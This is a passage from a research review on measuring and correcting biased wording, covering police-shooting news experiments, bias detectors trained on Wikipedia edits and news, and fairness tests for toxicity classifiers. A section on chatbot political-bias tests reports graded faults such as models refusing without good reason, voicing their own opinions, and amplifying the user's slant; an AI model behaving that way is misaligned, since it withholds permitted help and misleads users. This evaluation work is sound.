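They compared news of 5,759 police killings with news of 7,943 gun homicides by civilians, using about 467,000 sentences broadcast between 2013 and 2019. For the civilian cases, they kept only stories that named a suspect, so that journalists could have said who did it. At least one of the four structures appeared in 36% of sentences about police killings and 29% of those about killings by civilians. In the opening sentence of a story, the structures were about 40% more likely when the killer was a police officer. Across all sentences, the gap was 13 percentage points when the person the police killed had no reported weapon and 6 points when a weapon was reported.

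This pattern does not prove that journalists wanted to protect the police. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no sign that it varied with a station's ownership or political leaning, and little sign that it varied with how the local audience voted. For six police departments, they also found that less direct department statements about shootings went with less direct coverage, so journalists may simply be repeating their source's wording.

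Their experiment tested whether the wording affects readers. In March 2022, 2,402 people read a five-sentence story about the same real killing in one of four versions. Some of the stories also mentioned that the man "was reportedly armed". At the end, participants retold the story in their own words, and the researchers analysed half of the retellings.

| Opening of the story | Said in the retelling that an officer shot or killed the man | Used the active voice in the retelling |
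|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

The two "officer-involved" versions together reduced the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points. Mentioning the weapon, a central fact about the case, reduced it by the same amount. But mentioning the weapon cut support for legal penalties by 22%, compared with 8% for the "officer-involved" wording.

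The passive voice alone made no significant difference to any of these judgments. They seem to depend on whether the sentence states that the officer did the killing, so an editor who changes every passive verb to an active one may be fixing the wrong thing. Fan and colleagues think an editor can reduce lexical bias by turning active clauses into passive ones. Given this result, that would probably do little harm as long as "by a police officer" stays in, but the passive makes those words easy to drop.

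Most people who read "killed in an officer-involved shooting" still understood that an officer had shot the man. Moreno-Medina and colleagues infer that this wording changed how readers reacted to the information, but not what they understood. "Died" affected understanding as well as reactions, since about a quarter of the people who read that version did not say in their retelling that an officer had shot or killed anybody.

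### Tone belongs to the whole utterance

If a newspaper calls a day of cancelled trains "another triumph for the transport department", replacing "triumph" with "success" leaves the sarcasm intact. Grudging praise can insult someone without using a loaded word. "Her latest paper contains fewer errors than usual" is polite and possibly true, but it implies that her papers usually contain more errors.

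Similarly, condescension is often not openly critical and can even include insincere praise, as Wang and Potts (2019) explain in *TalkDown*. On their account, the speaker assumes that they have higher status than the listener, and the listener assumes that this is wrong. The same words may therefore be friendly between friends but condescending when a customer says them to a shop assistant.

To study this, they collected Reddit comments that quoted part of another person's comment and replied using a word related to condescension. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply was calling the quoted passage condescending. They labelled 4,992 examples, 65% of them as condescending, and the researchers added ordinary comments for comparison.

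Wang and Potts tested whether context helps BERT identify condescending comments, using data with 20 ordinary comments for each condescending one. BERT's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for condescending and ordinary comments, was 0.650 when it was given only the quoted passage, 0.684 when it was also given the preceding text, and 0.611 when it was given the preceding text alone.

They had predicted that context would be "decisive", but the gain was only 0.034. Most of the useful information was in the quoted passage. That doesn't help a word list much, because the model used the whole passage, which was typically about 18 words long. The experiment may also have understated the value of context, since the model had no information about how the two people were related, which is what separates the friend from the customer. When the researchers ran their best model on whole forums, it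 found the most condescension in one devoted to jokes, and they suspect that it was mistaking irony and sarcasm for condescension.

### Changing how active a character seems

A single verb can also affect how a passage portrays somebody. "Ana wandered" makes her seem aimless, while "Ana strutted" makes her seem decisive. Connotation frames, a resource that Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2017, record such implications for individual verbs, including how much agency, or capacity to act on the world deliberately, a verb gives its subject. "Pursue" implies high agency and "daydream" low agency, though neither is a loaded word in the ordinary sense.

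Ma and colleagues (2020), in *PowerTransformer*, used these frames to build a program that rewrites a sentence to give its character more or less agency. The program hides the verbs that signal agency, and a version of GPT, OpenAI's language model from 2018, fills the gaps. At each step, the program also favours words with the desired level of agency. In simplified form, the probability of a word is

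P(word) ∝ exp(l + βa)

Here l is the language model's score for the word, a is 1 if the word has the desired level of agency and 0 otherwise, and β is 5. Adding 5 to a word's score multiplies its odds relative to a word with a = 0 by about 148 (e⁵). The model will therefore usually choose a verb with the right agency unless that verb fits the sentence very badly.

On development data, the output had the desired level of agency 89% of the time, compared with 77% without the boost. The measure is partly circular, because Ma and colleagues checked the output against the same verb list they had used to steer it. But human judges also preferred the program's sentences to those of three alternatives when asked which better achieved the intended agency.

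The examples show what the edits cost:

| Original | Rewritten for higher agency |
|---|---|
| Allie was failing science class. | Allie was taking science class. |
| Darla wanted a soft drink. | Darla ordered a soft drink. |
| Clint paused on the trail. | Clint walked on the trail heading down. |

Each edit changes what happened. The program still averaged 0.96 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so the measure hardly detects this kind of change. Ma and colleagues deliberately allow some changes of meaning, because a program that can only paraphrase will tend to keep the bias. That is reasonable for fiction, where the author decides what Darla does. In a news report or a school record, writing that Allie is "taking" science when she is failing it would mislead readers by making her situation sound better than it is.

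Ma and colleagues also applied the program to 767 film scripts, in which men had more agency than women on average. They rewrote only the sentences about female characters, always to increase their agency. In their statistical model, the association between male characters and high-agency verbs went from 1.2 to −62.6, so the women ended up with far more agency than the men. Ma and colleagues present this as a successful reversal of the bias, but it did not produce parity. The program could not identify which women had been portrayed unfairly, so the researchers used it to try to make all of them more active.

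### How developers measure political slant in chatbots

A chatbot can answer a political question in measured language and still give one side better arguments. In recent tests of their own chatbots, AI companies therefore evaluate how the whole answer treats the question.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. For example, one question about the Mexican border contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and another contains the claim that the country "is being invaded". A second model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without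 a good reason.

Some of these faults show in particular words or punctuation, such as quotation marks used to mock the user's phrasing, but unequal coverage usually doesn't. OpenAI notes that one-sided framing or selective evidence can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct".

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The remaining bias was most often personal opinions, unequal coverage or amplification of the user's slant. It was greatest on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. It tested its own products with its own test and grader, so the comparison between its models is probably more informative than this estimate.

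Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and checks whether both answers show equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, the test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model loses marks if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test also measures refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing arguments. Words such as "however" and "although" are a clue to such acknowledgement, so this measure is close to counting hedges, but it counts them in the answer's favour and compares whether both sides receive them.

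Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These scores depend on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader for a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only called the issue complex, or when one side received clearly better arguments. Claude gave such pairs lower scores.

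Language models can disagree widely about whether an article is neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) compared articles on 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. Four language models rated each whole article against a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 rated only 25% neutral.

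But all four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Overall, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. So language models may be more reliable at comparing two sources than at deciding whether a given article is neutral. The definition of neutrality made little difference. When Vlahos and colleagues removed it for a sample, the judges gave the same rating 86% of the time.

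Another approach is to ask users. In a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived several popular models as leaning left, and a small change to the instructions made many models' answers seem more neutral. Asking users avoids relying on a machine to measure neutrality, but users may well be satisfied with an answer that leaves out an argument they have never heard.

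### Framing and tone are still made of words

Defenders of word-level methods can reply that every frame reaches the reader through words. Entman himself wrote that frames show in the presence or absence of keywords and stock phrases, as well as in the choice of sources and facts. PowerTransformer changes a character's portrayal by changing a verb. Fan and colleagues agree that an editor can reduce lexical bias by removing or replacing polarized words without altering the sentence's meaning. If 28% of slanted passages in the news are lexical, correcting them would be worthwhile even if the rest stayed as they were.

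The two kinds of bias can also overlap. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) gives an example of informational bias from BASIL in which a group spent the day "scurrying to make travel arrangements" after an unexpected call from Donald Trump. The detail may be slanted, but so is the word "scurrying", and "hurrying" would make the group look less ridiculous. An editor who only changes words may therefore be able to partly correct some of the 72%.

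*Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) partly supports the reply. In coverage of the gunman Salvador Ramos, right-leaning outlets used weaker expressions such as "is accused of shooting", while left-leaning outlets used stronger ones such as "burst in and killed". A program could find and change these phrases. But the right-leaning outlets also gave more attention to his mental and family troubles, and changing the phrases would not remove that difference.

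The reply works best for stock phrases. "Officer-involved shooting" is easy to put on a list, and both versions that shifted readers' judgments in the police experiment contained it. The Associated Press tried a similar remedy after the murder of George Floyd, when it advised reporters not to use neutral language when the police had shot somebody. Major outlets kept using "officer-involved" anyway, according to HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can’t Stop Describing Police Violence As ‘Officer-Involved’ Incidents*. Their failure to follow the advice is not evidence that it was bad.

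Even here, the list can only find the phrase. To change "a man died in an officer-involved shooting" to "a police officer killed a man", an editor has to know that the officer fired the fatal shot. The original sentence does not include that information, so a program working from the sentence alone would have to guess.

In practice, partial repair would also fix less than the 28% suggests. Fan and colleagues tested two general lists of opinionated words on BASIL, and the lists caught only 0.17% and 0.65% of the lexical bias. BERT, trained on their data, caught 29%, but only about a quarter of the words it flagged were right. Even if a tool perfectly corrected every biased word BERT found, it would fix roughly 8% of the marked slant (0.28 × 0.29). A newer model would probably find more, but it could not get past 28% without dealing with the facts.

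Removing loaded words could also make the remaining slant harder to notice. A reader who sees "barrage" and "guffaws" can tell that the reporter has taken a side and may read the rest more warily. Fan and colleagues suspect that informational bias affects unsuspecting readers more easily because it is subtle. None of these studies tested whether removing loaded words makes people trust a one-sided article more. This effect is only a possibility, but it is a reason to reread the whole article when a word is flagged, and not to label the article neutral once the word is gone.

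## Can people or machines identify the biased word?

Some biased words, such as "pilfered", are easy to spot, but many of those that Wikipedia's editors remove are not. Several teams have measured how often people and programs correctly identify the biased word.

### Finding the word in a sentence known to be biased

Recasens and colleagues took 230 sentences in which an editor had changed or deleted a single word to make the sentence more neutral, and tested whether their detector could identify that word. They had trained the detector on 1,843 similar sentences. They also showed each of the 230 sentences to ten paid online crowdworkers. The workers read Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and two examples, then typed the one word they thought made each sentence biased.

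| Method | Right on the first guess | Right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| Wikipedia's list of words to watch | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Lists of positive and negative words | 14.8% | 27.8% |
| List of subjective words | 16.5% | 33.9% |
| Recasens and colleagues' detector | 34.3% | 58.7% |
| Crowdworkers' most popular choice | 37.4% | 59.1% |

The crowd found the biased word in only seven more sentences than the detector did. Individual workers found it 30% of the time, less often than the group. Extra guesses did not improve the results for Wikipedia's list because most of the sentences contained no other words from it. A tool that highlighted three words per sentence would include the word the editor changed about 60% of the time, but at least two of the three highlights would be words the editor had left alone.

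The crowd and the detector shared only about a third of their correct answers. The crowd was better at spotting intensifiers such as "fantastic". Both struggled most with words that are loaded only within a particular subject. In "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", both chose "eschew", which sounds negative, but the editor had replaced "orthodox" with "mainstream trinitarian", presumably because "orthodox" can imply that other Christians' beliefs are wrong.

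Pryzant and colleagues later repeated the test with about 29 times as many training sentences.

| Method | Right on the first guess |
|---|---|
| Linguists' word lists and similar features | 39.5% |
| Crowdworkers | 54.3% |
| The words themselves | 58.4% |
| Recasens and colleagues' method, retrained | 61.7% |
| BERT | 74.4% |
| MODULAR's detector (BERT, word lists and topic) | 75.9% |

The 2013 method improved from 34% to 62% with the same basic design. The extra training data probably explains much of the gain, but may not explain all of it, because the test sentences were also different. Even the version that relied on the words themselves was right 58% of the time. A program can evidently learn a far better word list from editors' past decisions than the one Wikipedia's editors wrote by hand.

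BERT's further gain of about 13 points roughly indicates how much reading the whole sentence helps, although BERT also has general knowledge of English from its earlier training. Adding the linguists' lists to BERT made no statistically significant difference.

Pryzant and colleagues screened their crowdworkers with a five-question test on recognizing subjective wording, which about half of the 30,000 applicants failed. Recasens and colleagues had checked only that their workers were paying attention and understood English well enough. Pryzant's workers were better at identifying the biased word, but BERT still scored 20 points higher than they did.

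### One editor's change as the answer key

Both tests use sentences that an editor has already judged biased and fixed by changing one word, so they don't measure whether the program can tell if a sentence needs fixing. On an ordinary article, the same program would select the word it rated most likely to be biased in every sentence, including the neutral ones.

The tests also accept only the word that one editor changed. Suppose an article says "the brilliant general liberated the city", and an editor deletes "brilliant". A program that picks "liberated" gets no credit, even though another editor might well have changed that word first. Recasens and colleagues acknowledge that some of their detector's wrong answers were words that could introduce bias in another context.

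The editors' changes are usually sensible. In *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) checked 100 random edits with comments about point of view. They agreed that 82 reduced bias and thought the other 18 did no significant harm. This is reasonable evidence that the edits help, but not that the word an editor changed was the only biased one, or the most biased.

The answer key also favours the machines, because it is made up of Wikipedia editors' decisions. BERT had been trained on more than 50,000 such decisions, while the crowdworkers had seen a definition and a handful of examples. Its lead therefore means that it is better at predicting what an editor will change. If editors habitually miss some kind of slant, a program trained on their edits will learn to miss it too, and will score higher for doing so.

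### Deciding whether a whole sentence is biased

A detector that works on ordinary text has to tell biased sentences from neutral ones. To train one, Hube and Fetahu (2019), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, collected 280,538 Wikipedia statements that editors had changed, moved or deleted with a comment mentioning point of view. Three crowdworkers judged each of 5,000 of these statements. They had to assume that the statement was true and call it biased only if they could think of a more neutral wording.

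Only 37% of the statements were judged biased. One reason is that editors also complain about point of view when they object to something other than wording. One editor dismissed a newspaper's accusations as "not relevant here", and another objected that the same point already appeared elsewhere in the article. Editors had deleted 46% of the collected statements, so those have no replacement wording to learn from.

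The 37% is itself uncertain because the workers often disagreed. Hube and Fetahu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers' alpha was 0.124. With 37% of the labels "biased", two raters would disagree on about 47% of statements by chance, so this alpha implies that they disagreed on about 41%.

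Hube and Fetahu then trained recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry information forward from earlier words. The biased sentences were always those the crowdworkers had identified, but the neutral sentences came from three sources.

| Source of the neutral sentences | Method adapted from Recasens and colleagues | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Featured articles, which Wikipedia rates as its best | 64.6% | 81.9% |
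| Featured articles on similar subjects to the biased sentences | 66.6% | 80.8% |
| Disputed statements that crowdworkers called neutral | 62.2% | 69.1% |

In the easiest test, 91.7% of the sentences the best network flagged were biased, and it found 67% of the biased sentences. But many editors have polished a featured article, so the network may have been partly detecting good writing. Matching the subjects lowered its score by only about one point, which suggests it was not relying much on topic. The 69% in the last row is probably closest to what an editor could expect, since editors need help with disputed sentences far more than with finished ones. On 100 sentences from the history of Wikipedia's article on abortion, another version of the network was right between 64% and 68% of the time, depending on its training data.

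For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021) tried to get more reliable labels by training the raters. Their dataset, BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"), contains 3,700 sentences on controversial topics from 14 American news outlets. The experts were master's students with at least six months' experience working on media bias. They followed detailed guidelines, met weekly for the first three weeks to discuss their decisions, and had to be able to justify them.

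Crowdworkers had already labelled 1,700 of the sentences, so the two groups can be compared directly. Agreement (alpha) was 0.39 among the trained raters and 0.21 among the crowdworkers. The trained raters called 44% of the sentences biased and marked 1,530 words, while the crowdworkers called 60% biased and marked 3,283 words. People without training seem much more likely to treat strong language as bias.

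Trained people still disagreed a lot about particular words. When eight of them rated a sentence, a word was labeled biased if at least three marked it, so as many as five might not have marked it.

The best detector trained on BABE, a version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.804. Spinde and colleagues compared it with an older program that used word lists and grammar to look for biased words, and they counted a sentence as biased if the program found at least one. This method scored 0.569, so looking for individual biased words was a poor way to judge whether a sentence was biased, at least with that program.

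The detector's score of 0.804 suggests that it was about as reliable as one trained person. Five trained people rated each of the 3,700 sentences, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.40, which implies that any two of them disagreed on about 30% of the sentences. If they all made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would have matched the correct label about 82% of the time. Real raters don't fully meet these assumptions, so the comparison is approximate.

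### General-purpose language models

All the detectors described so far learned from labelled examples of bias. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could apply Wikipedia's policy without that training. ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 each judged 300 passages. Half were originals that an editor had found biased, and half were the editors' rewrites. Some of the instructions included the policy's rules, and some included ten examples of past decisions.

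The models were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4's best score was 63%. It scored 64% when it was also given 20 examples with explanations it had generated, but the difference is not meaningful. Neither the rules nor the examples significantly improved any model's accuracy.

This test was harder than the others because each neutral passage was an edited version of a biased one, and the two might differ by only a word. The odds of a correct answer were 86% higher when the editor had made a medium-sized change than when the change was small. Some of the passages labelled biased also look harmless out of context. One describes how far people can see over the Illinois plains and Lake Michigan on a clear day. An editor who could see the whole article may have had a good reason to change it, but nobody could tell what it was from the sentence alone.

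ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium also made opposite mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, although only half were. Mistral-Medium too often labeled biased passages neutral. GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally. All three models had the same instructions and passages, so their different standards of neutrality evidently came from their earlier training.

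Newer models still differ in this way, as the four model judges did in Vlahos and colleagues' 2026 comparison of encyclopedias. That comparison had no answer key, so it cannot show which model was most accurate. The smaller model in the 2026 toolkit UnBias-Plus caught most of the biased words in its test. That result measures recall, which ignores the harmless words a model flags, so it is not comparable with BERT's 74%.

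### Do detectors take account of context?

Hube and Fetahu give two sentences that a word list cannot tell apart. "Murder" is an accusation in the one that calls abortion "the murder of a human baby", but a legal fact in "In 2008 he was convicted of murder". A detector that processes the whole sentence could in principle learn the difference, and researchers have tested in several ways whether detectors do.

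In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) examined a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, trained on BABE. They noted that a BABE-trained model had classed "Donald Trump" as biased and "Hillary Clinton" as not biased when given the names alone, though neither name is slanted wording. When they removed the names from a test set of real sentences, macro-F1 fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so names influenced the detector's decisions but did not dominate them.

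Wessel and Horych also wrote sentences in which they could swap one group for another without changing whether the sentence was biased. The bias-detection tool showed classifier bias, performing better for some groups than for others. Its F1 was 0.91 for sentences about left-wing people and 0.80 for the same sentences about right-wing people. For gender, it was 0.75 with female terms and 0.68 with male ones.

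In one test, Wessel and Horych checked whether the detector could tell a writer's own bias from a quoted opinion. A reporter who calls a policy "a disastrous failure" is taking a side, but not if the reporter is only saying that critics call it that. The detector correctly flagged 82% of 50 biased statements presented as the writer's own. When the same statements were put in quotation marks and attributed to somebody else, the correct label became "unbiased", and the detector's accuracy fell to 48%.

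They conclude that the detector lacks contextual understanding. The figures support a milder conclusion. The detector flagged 41 of the 50 statements when they stood alone but only 26 when they were quoted, so attribution made a considerable difference, though not enough. The test used only one model and 50 statements, and its answer key is also questionable, because quoting somebody does not always make a sentence fair. Almost half of the informational bias that Fan and colleagues found in the news was inside quotations.

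GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in the tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged the passage for stating an opinion as a fact, but the passage only reported what the advertisement had said. Mistral-Medium similarly flagged a report that Iran's rulers had denounced neckties as "a decadent symbol of western oppression".

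#### Which words influence the score

Word-attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a detector's score. Wessel and Horych used one called LIME, which deletes or swaps words at random, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The most influential words each appeared only once in the data, and included "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness". A detector could reasonably give such strong words heavy weight, but the finding is more worrying alongside the quotation test, where strong words often outweighed the quote's attribution.

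Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, compared two BABE-trained detectors using SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the word is added to the other words in the sentence, over every possible order of adding them. Take a hypothetical two-word text, "dubious claims", which a detector scores as follows:

| Words the detector receives | Score for bias |
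|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| "dubious" | 0.6 |
| "claims" | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding "dubious" raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. For "claims", the increases are 0.1 and 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

In bias-detector, the words had stronger effects on average in false alarms than in correct detections, so an editor who saw the highlighted words would find the false alarms more convincing. The other detector, DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, showed the opposite pattern. These comparisons rest on just 37 false alarms for bias-detector and 12 for DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT. If the figures are averages per word, short sentences would also raise them, because the same total would be spread over fewer words.

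The same words appeared in correct detections and in false alarms, so no fixed weight for them could be right every time. "Illegal" pushed bias-detector towards "biased" in both, though less strongly in the false alarms. "Claims" contributed to the other detector's false alarms, and related forms such as "claimed" contributed to its correct detections.

Ghosh reports false-positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7% for the two detectors. These are shares of the sentences sampled for the word analysis, which included at most 100 correct detections and 100 correctly cleared sentences per detector. The usual false-positive rate is the share of all neutral sentences that a detector wrongly flags. Calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall, that rate is about 8.4% for bias-detector and 2.7% for DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT. The second detector flagged fewer sentences overall, and it also missed more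 of the biased ones (30% against 20%).

Even a false-positive rate of 8.4% can be a serious problem where bias is rare. Roughly half of the sentences in BABE are biased, but suppose only 50 of 1,000 sentences in a set of news reports are. Bias-detector would catch about 40 of them and also flag about 80 neutral ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The more cautious detector would catch about 35 and wrongly flag about 26, so its precision would fall from 97% on the test set to less than 60%.

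#### Swapping the names in the training data

In a follow-up paper, *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection*, Wessel (2025) tried to make the detector less sensitive to names and groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo found words for gender, religion, politics and similar categories in BABE's sentences and replaced them with words for opposing groups. For example, a sentence about a left-wing politician might be copied with a right-wing politician in their place and given the same label. This added nearly 11,000 sentences to the data. The method is a form of lexical debiasing applied to the bias detector.

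The detector's scores became more even in four of the six categories and stayed about as even in the other two. For political affiliation, the detector also became more accurate, with the average F1 rising from 0.86 to 0.94. But for gender, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.54, and the scores for male, female and non-binary terms became equal because all three got worse.

Wessel suggests that the swaps sometimes changed whether a sentence was biased. "She is caring and nurturing" may repeat a stereotype about women, while "He is caring and nurturing" may challenge one about men. If both sentences have the same label, one label may be wrong, and the detector would be trained on that error.

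### Weak detectors, untrained raters or no right answer

The early results were poor in good part because the detectors were weak. The best score for finding the editor's word rose from 34% with the 2013 detector to 76% with MODULAR's, and much of the gain came from a larger dataset. The mistakes with quotations also suggest weak detectors, since few people would deny that "the advertisement called Obama a hypocrite" can be a neutral report. Better models should be able to fix such errors.

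Low agreement is also partly due to the use of untrained raters. Training raised alpha from 0.21 to 0.39 on the same news sentences. Some of that improvement may reflect shared conventions rather than sharper perception, because the trained raters discussed their decisions as a group. People who have discussed whether "slammed" is biased will tend to agree afterwards, even if they are wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that the natural comparison for Wikipedia would be a panel of experienced editors, but they think one would be difficult to recruit.

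Neither explanation accounts for all of the disagreement. Even people who were selected, trained, and given guidelines and regular feedback reached an alpha of only 0.40. Agreement was lower in other news datasets, including one with an alpha of −0.05, slightly below chance. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (Spinde, 2021) lists readers' political views, knowledge of the topic, age and education as influences on what they perceive as biased. People also tend to see coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Training a detector further cannot remove these differences between readers.

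Wikipedia's history is another reason to doubt that each sentence has one right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues quote Reagle's 2007 observation that Wikipedians understand neutrality "not... so much as an end result, but as a process". They also cite Swarts's 2009 study of the article on clean coal technology, where editors rewrote 39 distinct facts a total of 142 times in three years. A dataset built from such edits labels each replaced wording as biased and each replacement as neutral. If a later editor changes the replacement too, the same words can appear under both labels.

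Johnson and colleagues likewise describe neutrality as the cumulative result of many edits, some of which look biased on their own. An editor who adds only criticism to an admiring article may make it more balanced. Standards vary between Wikipedia's language editions and subjects, and they have changed over time. A label from one editor on one day is therefore a record of a single step in a discussion that may have lasted years.

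Bias is more than a matter of taste. In the 2013 test, two crowdworkers chose the same word 41% of the time, when random choices would have matched about 5% of the time. Most of the passages that Ashkinaze and colleagues used were either easy or hard for the models. The easy biased ones usually contained an obvious giveaway, such as praise for a novel's "brilliant demonstration" and "excellent characterization". For words like these, the editor's change is probably close enough to a right answer. The argument that there is no single answer applies mainly to sentences without such a word, which are the ones where an editor would most want help.

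For this reason, Suresh and colleagues suggest asking which of two versions is more biased. They argue that the cut-off between "biased" and "neutral" is subjective and varies by topic, since a fairly neutral article about a political dispute may contain more opinion than a biased one about a scientific fact. Comparing versions avoids choosing a cut-off, and people agree more often when they do it. It also seems easier for programs. Suresh and colleagues cite a detector of promotional writing that was right 64.3% of the time when it judged texts one by one and 74.1% when it ranked them, although its developers had not trained it for ranking. A comparison can help an editor choose between "revealed" and "indicated". But one version will always come out as more biased, even when both are acceptable, so the editor still has to decide whether the sentence needs changing.

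## Does hiding words from a classifier make it fairer?

An editor has to work out which word makes a sentence biased, while an engineer who wants to hide group names from a classifier only needs a list of the names. But a classifier that cannot tell "Muslim" from "Christian" may still treat comments about Muslims unfairly.

### Swapping one group for another

One way to test a classifier is to change only the group in a sentence and check whether the score changes. Garg and colleagues, who gave "blindness" its name in 2019, found that their untreated classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 for toxicity and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. By their definition, a classifier is counterfactually fair if

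|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Here f(x) is the score for a text, Φ(x) is the set of versions of that text made by swapping group names, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The untreated classifier's scores for this pair differ by 0.96, so it fails with ε set at 0.05.

Blindness replaces every listed name with the same tag, so the swapped sentences are identical by the time they reach the classifier, and the difference is always zero. Garg and colleagues compared this with a method that leaves the names in but penalizes the classifier during training for scoring swapped versions differently:

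loss = J + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual penalty for getting labels wrong, g is the score before the program converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the difference matters. The last column below uses λ = 5.

| Sentence | Untreated | Blindness | Penalty for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
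| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A classifier can meet the definition by giving equal scores that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the untreated classifier flags one of these harmless sentences and the blind classifier flags four. The tag scores 0.54 by itself, presumably because it has taken on the associations of all the names it replaced. These are only five very short sentences, though. On real comments that mentioned the listed groups, the classifiers with smaller differences in score generally recognized more of the harmless comments.

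The blind classifier scored "Christian" differently because that word was not on the list. Garg and colleagues had deliberately left some names off to test whether they would benefit too. On short, harmless comments from an internet forum, blindness reduced the average score difference between swapped versions from 0.140 to zero for listed names, but only from 0.091 to 0.090 for unlisted ones. The penalty reduced the difference for unlisted names slightly more, to 0.076.

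### When the swap should change the label

Some swaps should change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a classifier that scores them equally must be wrong about at least one. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, which arise when a stereotype or slur applies to one group and not the other. They warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

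They tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to comments labelled harmless, since swapping the group in a harmless comment usually leaves it harmless. But the average difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had pushed the embeddings of the group names so close together that the classifier could hardly distinguish the names in any comment.

With the penalty applied to all comments, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the untreated one had caught, and caught 20 that the untreated one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, so asymmetry explains about a third of the new misses but not the other 56.

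Garg and colleagues did not publish the same count for blindness, but they compared its errors across groups. The average difference between groups in how often the classifier recognized harmless comments fell from 0.084 to 0.039, while the difference in how often it caught toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.114. Blindness therefore made the rate of false alarms more equal across groups but the rate of missed toxic comments less equal. Whether that is fairer overall depends on which error does more harm on a particular site.

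### Swapping gender in the training data

Engineers can also use swaps to change what the classifier learns. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) trained a classifier on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist, and it classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. For each tweet with gendered words, they then added a copy with the genders swapped and the same label, so that "woman" and "man" would be equally common under each label.

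They also tried "debiased" embeddings, from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. They tested each version on 1,152 template sentences, half about men and half about women. The results below are for a recurrent network. Each of the two middle columns shows the gap between men's error rate and the overall rate plus the gap between women's error rate and the overall rate, so zero means the rates are equal.

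| Treatment | ROC-AUC, tweets | Difference in false alarms | Difference in missed abuse | ROC-AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.633 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.658 |
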